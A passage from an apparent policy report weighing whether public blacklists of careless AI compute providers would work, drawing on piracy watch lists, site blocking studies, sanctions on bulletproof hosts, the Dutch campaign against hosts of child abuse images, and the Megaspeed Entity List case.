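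A company can remain on a watch list even after it improves. Rights holders said in 2023 that Pinduoduo, a large Chinese shopping app, took up to two weeks to remove a fake. In 2025 they complained that it took up to five working days. If both figures are right, Pinduoduo had made a real improvement, but it remained on the list. A provider that expects the lister to find new objections whatever it does has less reason to spend money on reform.

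### Hosting companies

USTR also names bulletproof hosts that rent servers to pirate sites. These companies attract abusive customers by ignoring complaints, and they are the closest match on the list to a careless compute provider. FlokiNET, for example, tells customers that the only identification it needs is a valid email address. Virtual Systems, reportedly based in Ukraine, serves more than five thousand infringing websites and other piracy services.

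Of the four hosts in the 2023 edition, DDoS-Guard, FlokiNET and Squitter were still listed in 2025, and USTR's criticisms of them had hardly changed. Amarutu was no longer listed, and USTR does not say in the 2025 edition whether it reformed, closed or changed its name. Virtual Systems joined the list in 2024 and Private Layer in 2025, so USTR now names five hosts. These entries show no sign that any host has started answering complaints.

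This is what the reform condition predicts, because these hosts have little respectable business to lose. Some advertise that they disregard American copyright notices, so revealing it on a list can't embarrass them. Governments have tried sanctions on hosts that serve criminals, which threaten a company's suppliers as well as its reputation.

### What users do when a site closes

USTR's entries track sites, so they don't show what visitors do after a site closes. When RARBG closed, many of its users reportedly moved to TorrentGalaxy, which by November 2023 was receiving about 38 million visits a month, slightly more than RARBG had when it closed. Researchers have to track the users themselves to find out whether people pirate less in total.

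In June 2011, German police shut down kino.to, the country's leading pirate streaming site. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2015) measures the effect using records of the websites that about 5,000 German internet users visited before and after the raid. In the four weeks after the raid, former users of kino.to cut their use of pirate sites by 30%, while their use of licensed film sites rose by only 2.5%. The reduction did not last, because other pirate sites were available and new ones soon opened.

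The closure also left several sites sharing a market that one had dominated, so the next raid would affect fewer people. If a lister drove the biggest host of abusive AI models out of business, it might likewise have to investigate several smaller hosts, some of which might be in less cooperative countries.

British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 other sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014, which allows a comparison between narrow and broad blocking. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2015), Danaher, Smith and Telang compared heavy users of the blocked sites, whose behaviour should change most if blocking works, with people who had used them little or not at all. The block on The Pirate Bay alone did little to reduce total piracy, because its users moved to other pirate sites or found ways round the block. When providers blocked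 19 sites together, piracy fell, and the affected users made about 12% more visits to paid legal services.

The same three researchers studied the third round in *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016). Visits to the 53 blocked sites fell by 90%, and visits to unblocked pirate sites did not rise. Total piracy among the affected users fell by only 22%, which implies that about a quarter of their piracy had gone through the blocked sites.

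Breadth probably matters because switching takes effort. Someone who loses one favourite site can go to their second choice, but someone who loses twenty has to search unfamiliar sites full of broken links and malicious advertisements, and may decide to pay for a subscription instead. The main effect of an AI blacklist with only three names would be to move careless customers to unlisted providers.

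An AI blacklist would probably achieve less than the British blocks, for two reasons. First, blocking is a much stronger measure than naming, because customers have to work around a block to reach a site but can simply open one that appears on the Notorious Markets List. Second, most film pirates have a lawful substitute at a modest price. A person who wants to make sexual images of a classmate, or a group that wants to attack a power company, has none and will search for longer.

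A broad blocklist also needs constant maintenance. In May 2026 a Paris court ordered services that look up web addresses to block six domains that showed pirated tennis. By late October the list had grown to 118. Van der Sar found in *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist* that nobody had removed any of them, although the US government had seized one months earlier and two expired domains now belonged to TorrentFreak, the news site he writes for. Quad9, one of the services under the order, decided to stop serving French users. Someone who added AI providers to a blacklist in batches and never rechecked them would soon be warning people about companies that had closed, or about the innocent new owners of their old addresses.

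### Cutting off money and suppliers

Many pirate sites depend on advertising revenue, and companies that would not knowingly support piracy often don't know where their advertisements appear. Police and trade bodies therefore give lists of pirate sites to advertisers and the companies that place their advertisements. The City of London Police shares its list with the advertising industry but does not publish it, to avoid directing the public to the sites.

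Batikas, Claussen and Peukert tested a European agreement of this kind in *Follow the money* (2019). The European Commission had brought advertising companies together in 2016 to stop funding pirate sites, and the companies finalised their commitments in 2018. When a browser opens a web page, it also contacts the companies that supply the page's advertisements and tracking tools. The researchers used old records of these contacts to see which advertising companies worked with which pirate sites before and after the agreement. Some companies cut their connections to the pirate sites and others did not.

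A watch list may do a pirate site little damage if only some advertising companies honour it. Suppose a site earns $1m a year from advertising, half of it through companies that honour the list. If the other companies fill that space at 60% of the old price, the site loses $200,000 instead of $500,000. It may well survive on the remaining $800,000, especially if it pays nothing for its films.

The HiAnime case gives an idea of how much piracy sites can still earn from advertising. *Vietnam indicts HiAnime operators over $12.85M* (2026), a VPN comparison site's account of the indictment, reports that the group earned about $12.85 million from pop-up advertisements placed by a single advertising network, which paid in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. USTR had listed the site and the advertising industry had its agreement, but the group needed only one willing network to earn that money.

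A site is more vulnerable when it depends on a few suppliers that it can't replace. Cineby, a pirate streaming site with more than 160 million visits in July 2026, began closing in August. Its operators blamed the loss of their two main video suppliers, one of them the Sflix group, which USTR had listed that March under the name MyFlixerz. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, attributes the closure to its own actions (Van der Sar, *MPA Takes Credit for Shutting Down Piracy Giants AnimeFLV and Cineby*). The association has an interest in claiming success, but both accounts could be true, since it could have closed Cineby by going after the suppliers.

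An AI lister would therefore benefit from finding out how many alternative suppliers there are before it publishes anything. There are many advertising networks, and one will usually take a pirate site's business. Few companies process card payments, which is why payment companies could pressure the model host Civitai, and even fewer make the most advanced AI chips. A list that persuaded most chip sellers could still fail, as the advertising agreement did, if the remaining sellers had enough chips to meet demand.

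## What network measurements show about sanctioned hosting companies

Sanctions freeze a hosting company's assets and forbid banks, suppliers and customers in the sanctioning country to deal with it, whereas the companies on the piracy list faced no penalty. In 2025 Western governments sanctioned three hosts that they accused of serving hackers: Stark Industries, Aeza and Media Land. Many of the internet's technical records are public, so security researchers could follow what each company did next, sometimes to the day.

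### How outsiders can follow a host

Every server on the internet has a numerical address, and hosting companies hold these addresses in blocks. A regional registry publishes the name of the organisation that holds each block. Traffic can reach a block only if a network, identified by its own number, announces the block to the rest of the internet. Anyone can look up which network announces a block today, and archives show which network announced it in the past. If a sanctioned company's addresses pass to another company, these records usually show when.

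Security companies also run honeypots, which are decoy computers connected to the internet. A honeypot has no real users, so anyone who tries to log in is probably looking for machines to break into. The logs show whether attacks still come from a listed host's addresses.

These measurements have limits. The registry shows the name a holder gave, which may not be that of the person in charge, and an address can be online without a paying customer using it. Honeypots miss customers who run fake shops or store stolen data. Most measurements also come from companies that sell protection against such hosts, which have an interest in finding them active. But rivals can check the public records, and for Stark several companies independently found the same thing.

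### Stark Industries

Stark registered as a British company in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pro-Russian hackers soon used its servers to flood European websites with traffic until they stopped working. Two Moldovan brothers owned and ran Stark, which resold the services of their main company, PQ.Hosting.

The EU sanctioned Stark and the brothers on 20 May 2025, 12 days after the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe reported that a leaked EU document proposed to list them. *One Step Ahead*, a reconstruction of the case by the security company Recorded Future, found that a new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, appeared in the registry on 13 May. By 16 May it held Stark's network number. On 29 May PQ.Hosting announced that it had ceased to exist and that a new brand, THE.Hosting, had taken over its assets. The company behind the brand was WorkTitans,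 a Dutch firm that presented itself on its website as a recruitment agency.

Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective", with no lasting disruption to Stark's services. The leak of the plan helped Stark, but the sanctions might have failed even without it. Stark had passed blocks of Russian IP addresses to a new Moscow company in April, before any press report, so its owners may have already expected sanctions.

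The EU's list also omitted MIRhosting, the Dutch company that provided Stark's other main connection to the internet, although KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, had identified its role a year earlier. Recorded Future says the list left out PQ.Hosting too, but KrebsOnSecurity reports that the EU sanctioned that company.

When THE.Hosting's IP addresses moved to a new network, the attacks moved with them. Honeypots run by the security company ELLIO first recorded activity from the new network on 5 August 2025. By November and December, they were logging more than two million scanning sessions a month from it, and the old network had gone quiet, according to ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*. GreyNoise, which runs its own sensors, saw the same shift between August and November.

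On 18 May 2026, a year after the listing, Dutch financial investigators arrested the men who ran WorkTitans and MIRhosting and seized more than 800 servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the men are charged with making economic resources available to sanctioned parties. The listing therefore supplied the legal basis for the arrests. MIRhosting's founder denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the EU acted. MIRhosting suspended its service to WorkTitans while it investigated.

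The scanning continued through the raid. ELLIO counted about 20 attacking addresses on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. But by 26 May, roughly a third of the address ranges ELLIO had seen in use over the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet, and none had come back under another network number. ELLIO concluded that the operation had "shrunk, not relocated". Eight days is too short to show that the reduction lasted, but the original sanctions had produced no similar reduction.

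### Aeza and Media Land

The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host, on 1 July 2025, along with two affiliated companies and four people. It accused them of serving ransomware gangs and drug markets. On 10 July, a British company called Hypercore obtained a new network number. Ten days later, addresses from one of Aeza's networks began moving to Hypercore's network, according to Silent Push, a security company that tracks such hosts. Hypercore's network soon had more than 2,100 addresses.

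The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November, along with Aeza's new director and two companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that officials described as fronts (*US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*, from The Record). Aeza took less than three weeks to start moving addresses to Hypercore, and the governments took another four months to sanction Hypercore. A blacklist updated at this pace will often name companies that their operators can easily abandon.

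The United States, Britain and Australia added Media Land, also Russian, to their sanctions lists that November. This time the governments named its sister companies and leaders at once, which should have made it harder to carry on under another familiar name. But Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found that the company was still using its own network, which announced about 2,048 addresses between 22 and 29 January 2026. Its servers were scanning for poorly secured devices, most often in Brazil, and hosting websites that imitated delivery companies. Team Cymru gives no figures from before the listing, so its measurements don't show whether Media Land shrank.

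Media Land depended on two other companies, one Russian and one based in Britain, to carry its traffic. Zach Edwards, an analyst at Silent Push, told CyberScoop (*Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers*) that Media Land would stay online until these carriers cut it off. A list that names every company in a group can therefore have little visible effect if the group's suppliers keep serving it.

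### What the address records leave out

Address records are good evidence of rebranding but much weaker evidence of whether customers left. Of the 35 location-hiding services that GreyNoise had identified on Stark's old network, 24 also appeared on the new one and 11 did not, while nine others had joined. Some of the 11 may have left because of the sanctions, but customers often change hosts anyway, and GreyNoise did not compare Stark with an unsanctioned host.

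An anonymous KrebsOnSecurity reader who runs servers reported that malicious traffic from Stark's network had fallen sharply but reappeared at unrelated hosts instead of Stark's successors, perhaps because customers "got cold feet". This is one person's impression, and it conflicts with what ELLIO and GreyNoise measured. But some customers could have followed Stark while others switched to rivals. If so, the sanctions took business from Stark but did little to reduce total harm.

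The burden on a sanctioned host is even harder to measure. Stark's owners had to set up companies, move equipment and explain the new name to customers. A sanctioned host may also lose its bank, though GreyNoise notes that Stark accepted cryptocurrency, which would have made that less damaging. After the Media Land listing, Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, argued that such measures are weaker than a takedown but still make it much harder for these hosts to operate. His claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without the companies' accounts.

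The 2026 evidence doesn't settle whether follow-up listings work better than first ones. Silent Push's figures for Hypercore date from July 2025, four months before the governments listed it, so they can't show the second listing's effect. The Dutch raid is more informative. It removed hardware that cost money to replace, and THE.Hosting told customers that their data was permanently lost. Losing everything stored with a host gives a customer a stronger reason to leave than reading that the host has changed its name.

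### The Dutch campaign against child abuse images

The Dutch government also tried naming hosts, but it targeted a very different kind of company. The Netherlands has excellent internet infrastructure, and for years its servers held a large share of the child sexual abuse images found online. Most were on ordinary image-sharing sites that criminals misused. The companies renting servers to those sites had agreed in 2018 to get such images removed within 24 hours of a notice from the national hotline.

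In June 2020 the Dutch justice minister wrote to 17 hosts with child sexual abuse images on their servers and gave them until September to act. In October he named two, NForce and IP Volume. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICT companies should do more to remove child sexual abuse* (2020) explains why. NForce, a medium-sized company, had received 179,610 notices in eight months, almost 94% of the national total. IP Volume had put up technical and other obstacles to notices from the reporting hotline, and dealt with them only after the hotline passed them to the police.

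Delft University of Technology measured the response. Its researchers used registry records to match each reported image to a host, and hotline staff then checked by hand whether a sample of images was still online after 24 and 48 hours. The results come from three editions of a report on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), starting with Lone, Gañán and van Eeten (2020), in *CSAM Hosting Monitor*, and continuing with Lone and colleagues (2022) and Lone and colleagues (2023). The table gives the share of sampled images removed within 24 hours:

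| Host | August 2020 | December 2021 to January 2022 | November to December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NForce | 86% | 100% | 78% |
| Leaseweb | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| HostSlim | not measured | 38% | 96% |
| Telegram Messenger Inc (unrelated to the app) | not measured | 6% | 87% |
| KnownSRV | not measured | 83% | 58% |
| Amarutu | not measured | 9% | 4% |
| All hosts in the sample | 84% | 87% | 40% |

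NForce disputes its 78% figure and says every image was removed in time, according to its own logs. HostSlim and Telegram Messenger Inc improved greatly within a year. KnownSRV got worse, and Amarutu, which was also on the 2023 piracy list, did almost nothing. Amarutu accounts for much of the sharp drop in the overall figure, which would have been 59% without it.

NForce removed images faster, and in late 2021 it also asked some lawful image-sharing sites to leave because they could not stop criminals from uploading to them. The number of images reported on its servers fell from about 269,000 in 2021 to under 1,600 in 2022. Lone and colleagues think it unlikely that the hosts would have done so much without the government's campaign. This is a judgement, since there was no comparison group, but NForce had a lot to gain from getting off the top of that ranking.

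The letters also seemed to increase use of a free service that checks uploads against known abuse images. The service checked 67 million images in early July 2020 and 18.2 billion in September. But only four of the 20 sites with the most reported images had adopted it by then, and the Delft researchers couldn't tell how much difference it made.

In 2021, IP Volume dropped out of the top five hosts by number of reported images. That autumn it asked to see the evidence against it, compared the university's data with its own logs, and found wrong times and missing notices. Correcting these errors did not change the ranking, but the researchers found the check so useful that they repeated it with two other hosts. Anyone compiling a blacklist of AI providers could do the same before publishing, and would probably lose fewer disputes afterwards.

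### Where the images went

The sites that left NForce moved abroad, some to countries with no hotline, where removal is slower or doesn't happen at all. At NForce, these sites had quickly taken down what the hotline reported. NForce's sincere reform may therefore have made part of the problem worse, because the same images could now stay online longer.

Other Dutch hosts accounted for a growing share of the remaining reported images. The number reported at hosts other than NForce rose from about 26,000 in 2021 to 59,000 in 2022, more than half of them at Amarutu. That increase equals only about an eighth of the fall at NForce. The rest of the images might have moved abroad, disappeared or escaped notice.

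The national total of reports can't settle the matter, because it depends on which organisations are looking for the images. In March 2020, a Canadian hotline that had found many of them stopped sharing its reports with the Dutch hotline, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation became the main source. Reports fell after the minister's letters in 2020, but Lone and colleagues attributed much of the drop to changes in the data. Reports rose again in 2021 even though hosts were doing more.

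The Internet Watch Foundation traced more than 83,000 web addresses with child sexual abuse material to the Netherlands in 2024, still more than to any other country, according to Duboust (2025). This count isn't comparable with the university's, but it is hard to reconcile with lasting national success.

Under a decree in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2026), a Dutch authority has been able since 1 July 2024 to fine hosts that refuse to cooperate, and to publish its decisions. Hosts that ignored the earlier campaign now risk fines as well as damage to their reputation.

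### Careless hosts and complicit hosts

Hosting companies fall into two fairly distinct groups. In the last Delft sample, 17 of 39 hosts had more than 80% of the images removed within a day, 16 had less than 20% removed, and six were in between. Dialogic, a Dutch research firm, found that voluntary removal worked for most reports, but a small group of "bad hosters" cooperated poorly or not at all.

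A careless host has lawful customers and can stay in business without the abusive ones. NForce gave up some business but kept the rest, so reform was worthwhile, as the reform condition would predict. A complicit host sells protection from complaints, so its business depends on abusive customers. Stark, Aeza and Media Land responded to sanctions by moving or carrying on, because cooperating would have meant giving up the protection they sold.

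Slow removal alone doesn't prove complicity, since a host may be inexperienced. Telegram Messenger Inc's removal figure rose from 6% to 87% in a year. A lister can, with little effort, help distinguish inexperienced hosts from complicit ones by sending a detailed notice and checking again after a deadline. Dutch criminal law similarly protects a host from prosecution as an intermediary if it obeys an order to make illegal material inaccessible, but not if it disobeys, according to a government study published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025).

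A host can cooperate on one kind of abuse and profit from another. In late 2022 the Delft researchers checked 61 child abuse images on Stark's servers and found that all of them were gone within 24 hours, compared with 22% of those on Aeza's. All of Stark's images were on one site, whose owner may have removed them, but a blacklist based on this measure would have counted Stark among the best hosts in the Netherlands. Recorded Future describes hosts that answer some complaints so that they can deny being criminal. An AI compute provider could likewise pass a test of its customer checks while knowingly renting to one group of attackers, so the people who maintain a blacklist have to test for the particular conduct they want to stop.

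## Compute providers: the first listings and proposals for safety-based lists

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, on its Entity List. The department acted because it feared that chips would reach unauthorised users, not because of how safely Megaspeed's customers built or used AI. The case is therefore better evidence about what a listing does to a compute provider than about a list based on safety. In theory, a compute provider should be easier to hurt than the hosting companies that Western governments sanctioned in 2025. Stark, one of those companies, could keep operating with ordinary servers under a new name, whereas a large AI cloud needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, nearly all of which contain American technology.

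### How the Entity List works

A committee controls the list. Its members are officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a name by majority vote but can remove or change an entry only by unanimous vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency.

This makes it much harder to get off the list than onto it. Suppose four departments vote independently, and each has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal. A proposal to list a company would pass 82% of the time, while an equally convincing proposal to delist it would pass 41% of the time. Real departments confer, so the true odds will differ, but any one of them can keep a company on the list.

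Under the export regulations, the committee can list an organisation if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. The committee doesn't have to prove an offence or hear from the company first, and the department can publish the listing without asking for public comment. The EU, by contrast, normally lets an airline defend itself before banning it.

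Anyone who wants to send a listed company the goods covered by its entry needs a licence. Each entry also states how officials will treat applications. The usual policy is a "presumption of denial", which means that officials expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a good reason not to. This is slightly less than a ban because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security points out, exporters can still apply.

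The Entity List restricts what a company can receive, but it does not freeze the company's bank account, as sanctions do, or forbid customers from renting its machines. A listed cloud provider can therefore keep earning money from the chips it already has.

To get off the list, a company writes to the committee and explains why it should be removed. BIS estimates that such a request takes 15 hours to prepare, but there is no action plan like the one the FATF agrees with a grey-listed country, so the company may have to guess what would satisfy all the departments. According to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), BIS cleared the electronics distributor Arrow to resume normal business just ten days after Arrow took action. But Arrow is a large American company with a lot of lawful trade to protect, and a small foreign cloud company may not get the same treatment.

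### Subsidiaries and the suspended 50% rule

A listing normally covers the named company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. A listed group can therefore buy chips through a sister company until the committee lists that company too.

BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. BIS adds together the shares of all listed owners (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so the rule covers a joint venture in which two listed companies each own 30%.

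This would make rebranding harder, because a new subsidiary would be restricted from its first day. It would also give exporters more work, since they would have to find out who owns each customer instead of just searching for a name. An owner could still avoid the restrictions by cutting a stake to 49% or putting it in a relative's name.

BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, after trade talks between the United States and China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it until 10 January 2027. Because the rule was suspended when the committee listed Megaspeed, the committee had to name every company it wanted to cover.

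### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. It reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware after 2023, including more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). American rules largely barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but they could usually rent the same chips in Malaysian data centres.

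That rental business was largely lawful. BIS concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Smuggling the chips into China would be illegal, and American investigators suspected Megaspeed of doing so.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

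The listing came 17 months after that visit and names three companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), anyone sending these companies an item subject to American export rules now needs a licence, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. Officials cited a "significant risk" that the companies are helping, or will help, to divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not accuse them of having diverted any. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody had reported criminal charges against it by the time of the listing.

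One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Megaspeed customer and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Some of Megaspeed's largest recorded transactions were with Apex. Listing a customer together with its provider makes displacement harder, because Apex can't simply order chips for itself in Singapore. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions and that it will use every legal avenue to protect its rights.

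### Why the listing took so long

The delay had several causes. The Commerce Department had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors often prefer not to forewarn a suspect, although Megaspeed had known of the investigation since the visit in June 2025. Diplomacy probably mattered too. President Trump defended his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying he was careful not to upset China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other departments had pushed for a listing and that Commerce "had the pen".

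A scandal at Nvidia then drew attention to the case. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that members of Congress used the scandal to demand a listing. One senator proposed a law that would have given the Commerce Department 30 days to decide. The department posted the listing within hours of Jensen Huang's return.

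The evidence against Megaspeed may have grown in those 17 months, but the timing suggests that political pressure mattered more. This weakens the list as a deterrent, because a provider deciding whether to reform needs some idea of how likely it is to be listed. A cloud company could easily conclude from this case that it won't be listed unless its conduct embarrasses someone important.

### What the gap allowed

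Nvidia's "no sell" decision was in effect a blacklist kept by one supplier, but it did not stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips. In November 2025, five months after the decision, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia. Bloomberg found the imports in Malaysian trade records (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The chips were worth about $787 million, or $45,000 each. Their number equals about an eighth of all the chips that Megaspeed reportedly acquired after 2023.

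Nvidia sells many of its chips through companies that build them into servers, which may be how Megaspeed got them. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia, in figures it gave American officials, had undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through these companies by 50,000. It is hard for a supplier to stop indirect sales without an accurate count of them.

It isn't clear how firm Nvidia's refusal was. A spokesman said that the ban on sales to Megaspeed took effect in June 2025 and remained in place, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. But in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told it did not. As late as November 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, so a server maker that looked it up would have found Nvidia's endorsement.

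A public listing in June 2025 would have put every seller under a legal duty and probably stopped at least the honest ones. Megaspeed might still have bought through a company the committee had overlooked. The Californian server maker Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server company that has been on the Entity List since 2023. Inspur's listing did not stop Aivres from selling Nvidia hardware to Megaspeed.

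Internal records that Reuters obtained cover 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts the recorded contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware at $13.3 billion. Apex paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and ordered another 440 for $1.52 billion. The recorded total far exceeds the value of the hardware Megaspeed reportedly acquired, so much of what was ordered may never have arrived.

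The records show that a company under investigation could do business on this scale while the departments argued over whether to list it. They do not identify the end users of the computing power or establish that any hardware reached China.

### What has happened since the listing

Less than two weeks after the listing, there were few effects to measure. Megaspeed's largest landlord had dropped it as a tenant before the listing, possibly in response to the press coverage or the investigation. Nvidia said that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it. If Nvidia keeps to that, Aivres, one of Megaspeed's suppliers, will also have lost business, which Megaspeed's listing and Aivres's own links to Inspur would explain equally well.

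Lawyers also disagreed about what the listing forbids. Earlier listings of companies that bought AI chips often carried a footnote extending the restrictions to foreign-made products that contain American technology, but Megaspeed's has none. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, questioned whether the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips at all, since most are made in Taiwan. BIS replied that its rules already cover every advanced AI chip shipped abroad and that selling one to Megaspeed is now unlawful. BIS is probably right about its own rules, but a chip seller in Taiwan or Malaysia needs to be able to tell from an entry whether it applies.

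Nobody has yet published evidence that Megaspeed changed its conduct, or evidence of where its customers went. Its monthly imports would be a useful first measure of the listing's effect, because Malaysian trade records exist for the period before it. Imports by other cloud companies in the region would matter just as much, because if Megaspeed's imports fall to zero while a new company's rise by the same amount, the listing will have hurt Megaspeed without reducing overall access to chips.

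### Licensing a whole class of data centres

A week before the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on remote access to chips, which doesn't depend on naming companies. Since 19 November 2026, sellers anywhere in the world have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will rent a lot of computing power to companies from China and certain other places. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS decides applications case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of denial.

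The rule also applies to chips already in a data centre. If the centre later starts renting them to such customers on a large scale, its owner or operator must get a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions.

Under a separate requirement, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers these countries to have a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report certain information, which gives American clouds an advantage over local ones.

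Licensing a class avoids some of the problems of naming firms. If the committee lists Megaspeed alone, its customers can go to a rival that was just as careless, and the rival earns more by staying careless. The licensing rule requires both firms to get permission to serve those customers. It also covers a new company under a new name as soon as it orders chips, without BIS first having to spend two years investigating it.

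But a class rule, unlike naming Megaspeed alone, also burdens innocent companies. A university spinout in Jakarta that wants chips for medical research now has to find a seller willing to apply for a licence, and a seller may not bother for a small order. Banks drop small clients in grey-listed countries for much the same reason.

The worldwide requirement also depends on what the seller knows. BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' owners, but a Chinese developer could rent through a shell company that a foreign partner appears to own. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop. Outsiders could find it hard to tell whether a customer is running one or training a language model.

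In practice, a licensing rule sets out in advance what a provider must do, and regulators can punish evasion by adding the provider to the Entity List. This combination is closer than the Megaspeed listing was to the approach preferred in theory, a warning with a deadline.

The worldwide requirement depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, because BIS is worried about foreign governments using AI for weapons and espionage. It still isn't a safety rule, since a reckless American laboratory or a European criminal group can rent the same chips without triggering it.

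### Customer checks as a safety measure

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had earlier argued for customer checks for safety reasons also. In their 2023 paper on a know-your-customer scheme, they proposed that the US government require compute providers to verify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time so that the scheme continued to cover the most advanced models without affecting most customers.

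They preferred this to only limiting chip sales because a provider can control how much computing power a customer gets and can cut it off at any time. A government has no such control over a chip once it has left the country. Heim and other colleagues built on the idea in their 2024 paper on governing through the cloud.

These proposals would make a blacklist possible, though they don't create one. Nobody can fairly list a provider for failing to check its customers until someone has decided which checks it must make. If the law required those checks, an inspector could test whether providers make them and publish the names of those that don't.

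In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a version of this, a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The draft included a power that resembles a blacklist. If the department found that a foreign reseller's services were helping hackers, it could have barred American providers from keeping an account for that reseller or set conditions on the account. It could have taken similar measures against a whole foreign jurisdiction with many such resellers. A careless reseller of Amazon's or Microsoft's computing power would have had nothing to sell once its account was closed. The power would have had little effect on a company like Megaspeed that owns its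 chips.

The main objection was that honest American providers would lose customers to foreign ones that asked for less information. The draft covered foreign resellers of American services but not independent clouds in other countries. Privacy was also a concern, because providers would have collected identity documents from many customers who had done nothing suspicious.

The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule, and on his first day back President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the reports on AI training. In November 2026, BIS introduced a narrower duty, telling data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Egan and Heim had wanted to warn governments of dangerous AI development, but the new checks are meant to find Chinese ownership, and a provider could carry them out fully without knowing what its customers are doing.

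### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation certify countries that regulate their AI industries to an agreed standard. The organisation would leave each government to supervise individual companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national authorities instead of airlines.

Participating countries would enforce the certificates through trade. They would refuse to export AI chips to countries without a certificate, and would refuse imports whose production had relied on uncertified AI. A government that tolerated careless compute providers would therefore put its whole technology sector at risk.

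A certification scheme like this limits displacement because a country can't get chips until it is certified. A blacklist treats a country as acceptable until the lister names it, which gives a new haven some time to operate. But certification may shut out a poor country with no AI industry and few inspectors, even though nothing dangerous happens there.

The proposal also needs the United States and China to join. Each would have to let outsiders judge its regulation, and neither has shown much interest in that. A scheme without China might still work for a while, since American companies and their allies dominate the chip supply, but it would weaken as China's own chips improved.

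Governments have not created the organisation. The nearest equivalent was the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into groups with different access to chips and let data-centre companies earn larger allowances by meeting security standards. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, never enforced it, and repealed it in the data-centre rule of November 2026. The new rule also sorts countries, by the risk that chips will be diverted, but a government can't get its country off the list of five by adopting AI safety standards.

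### Have private ratings improved security?

ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating of compute providers, takes security into account, so a low grade is somewhat like an entry on a blacklist with no legal force.

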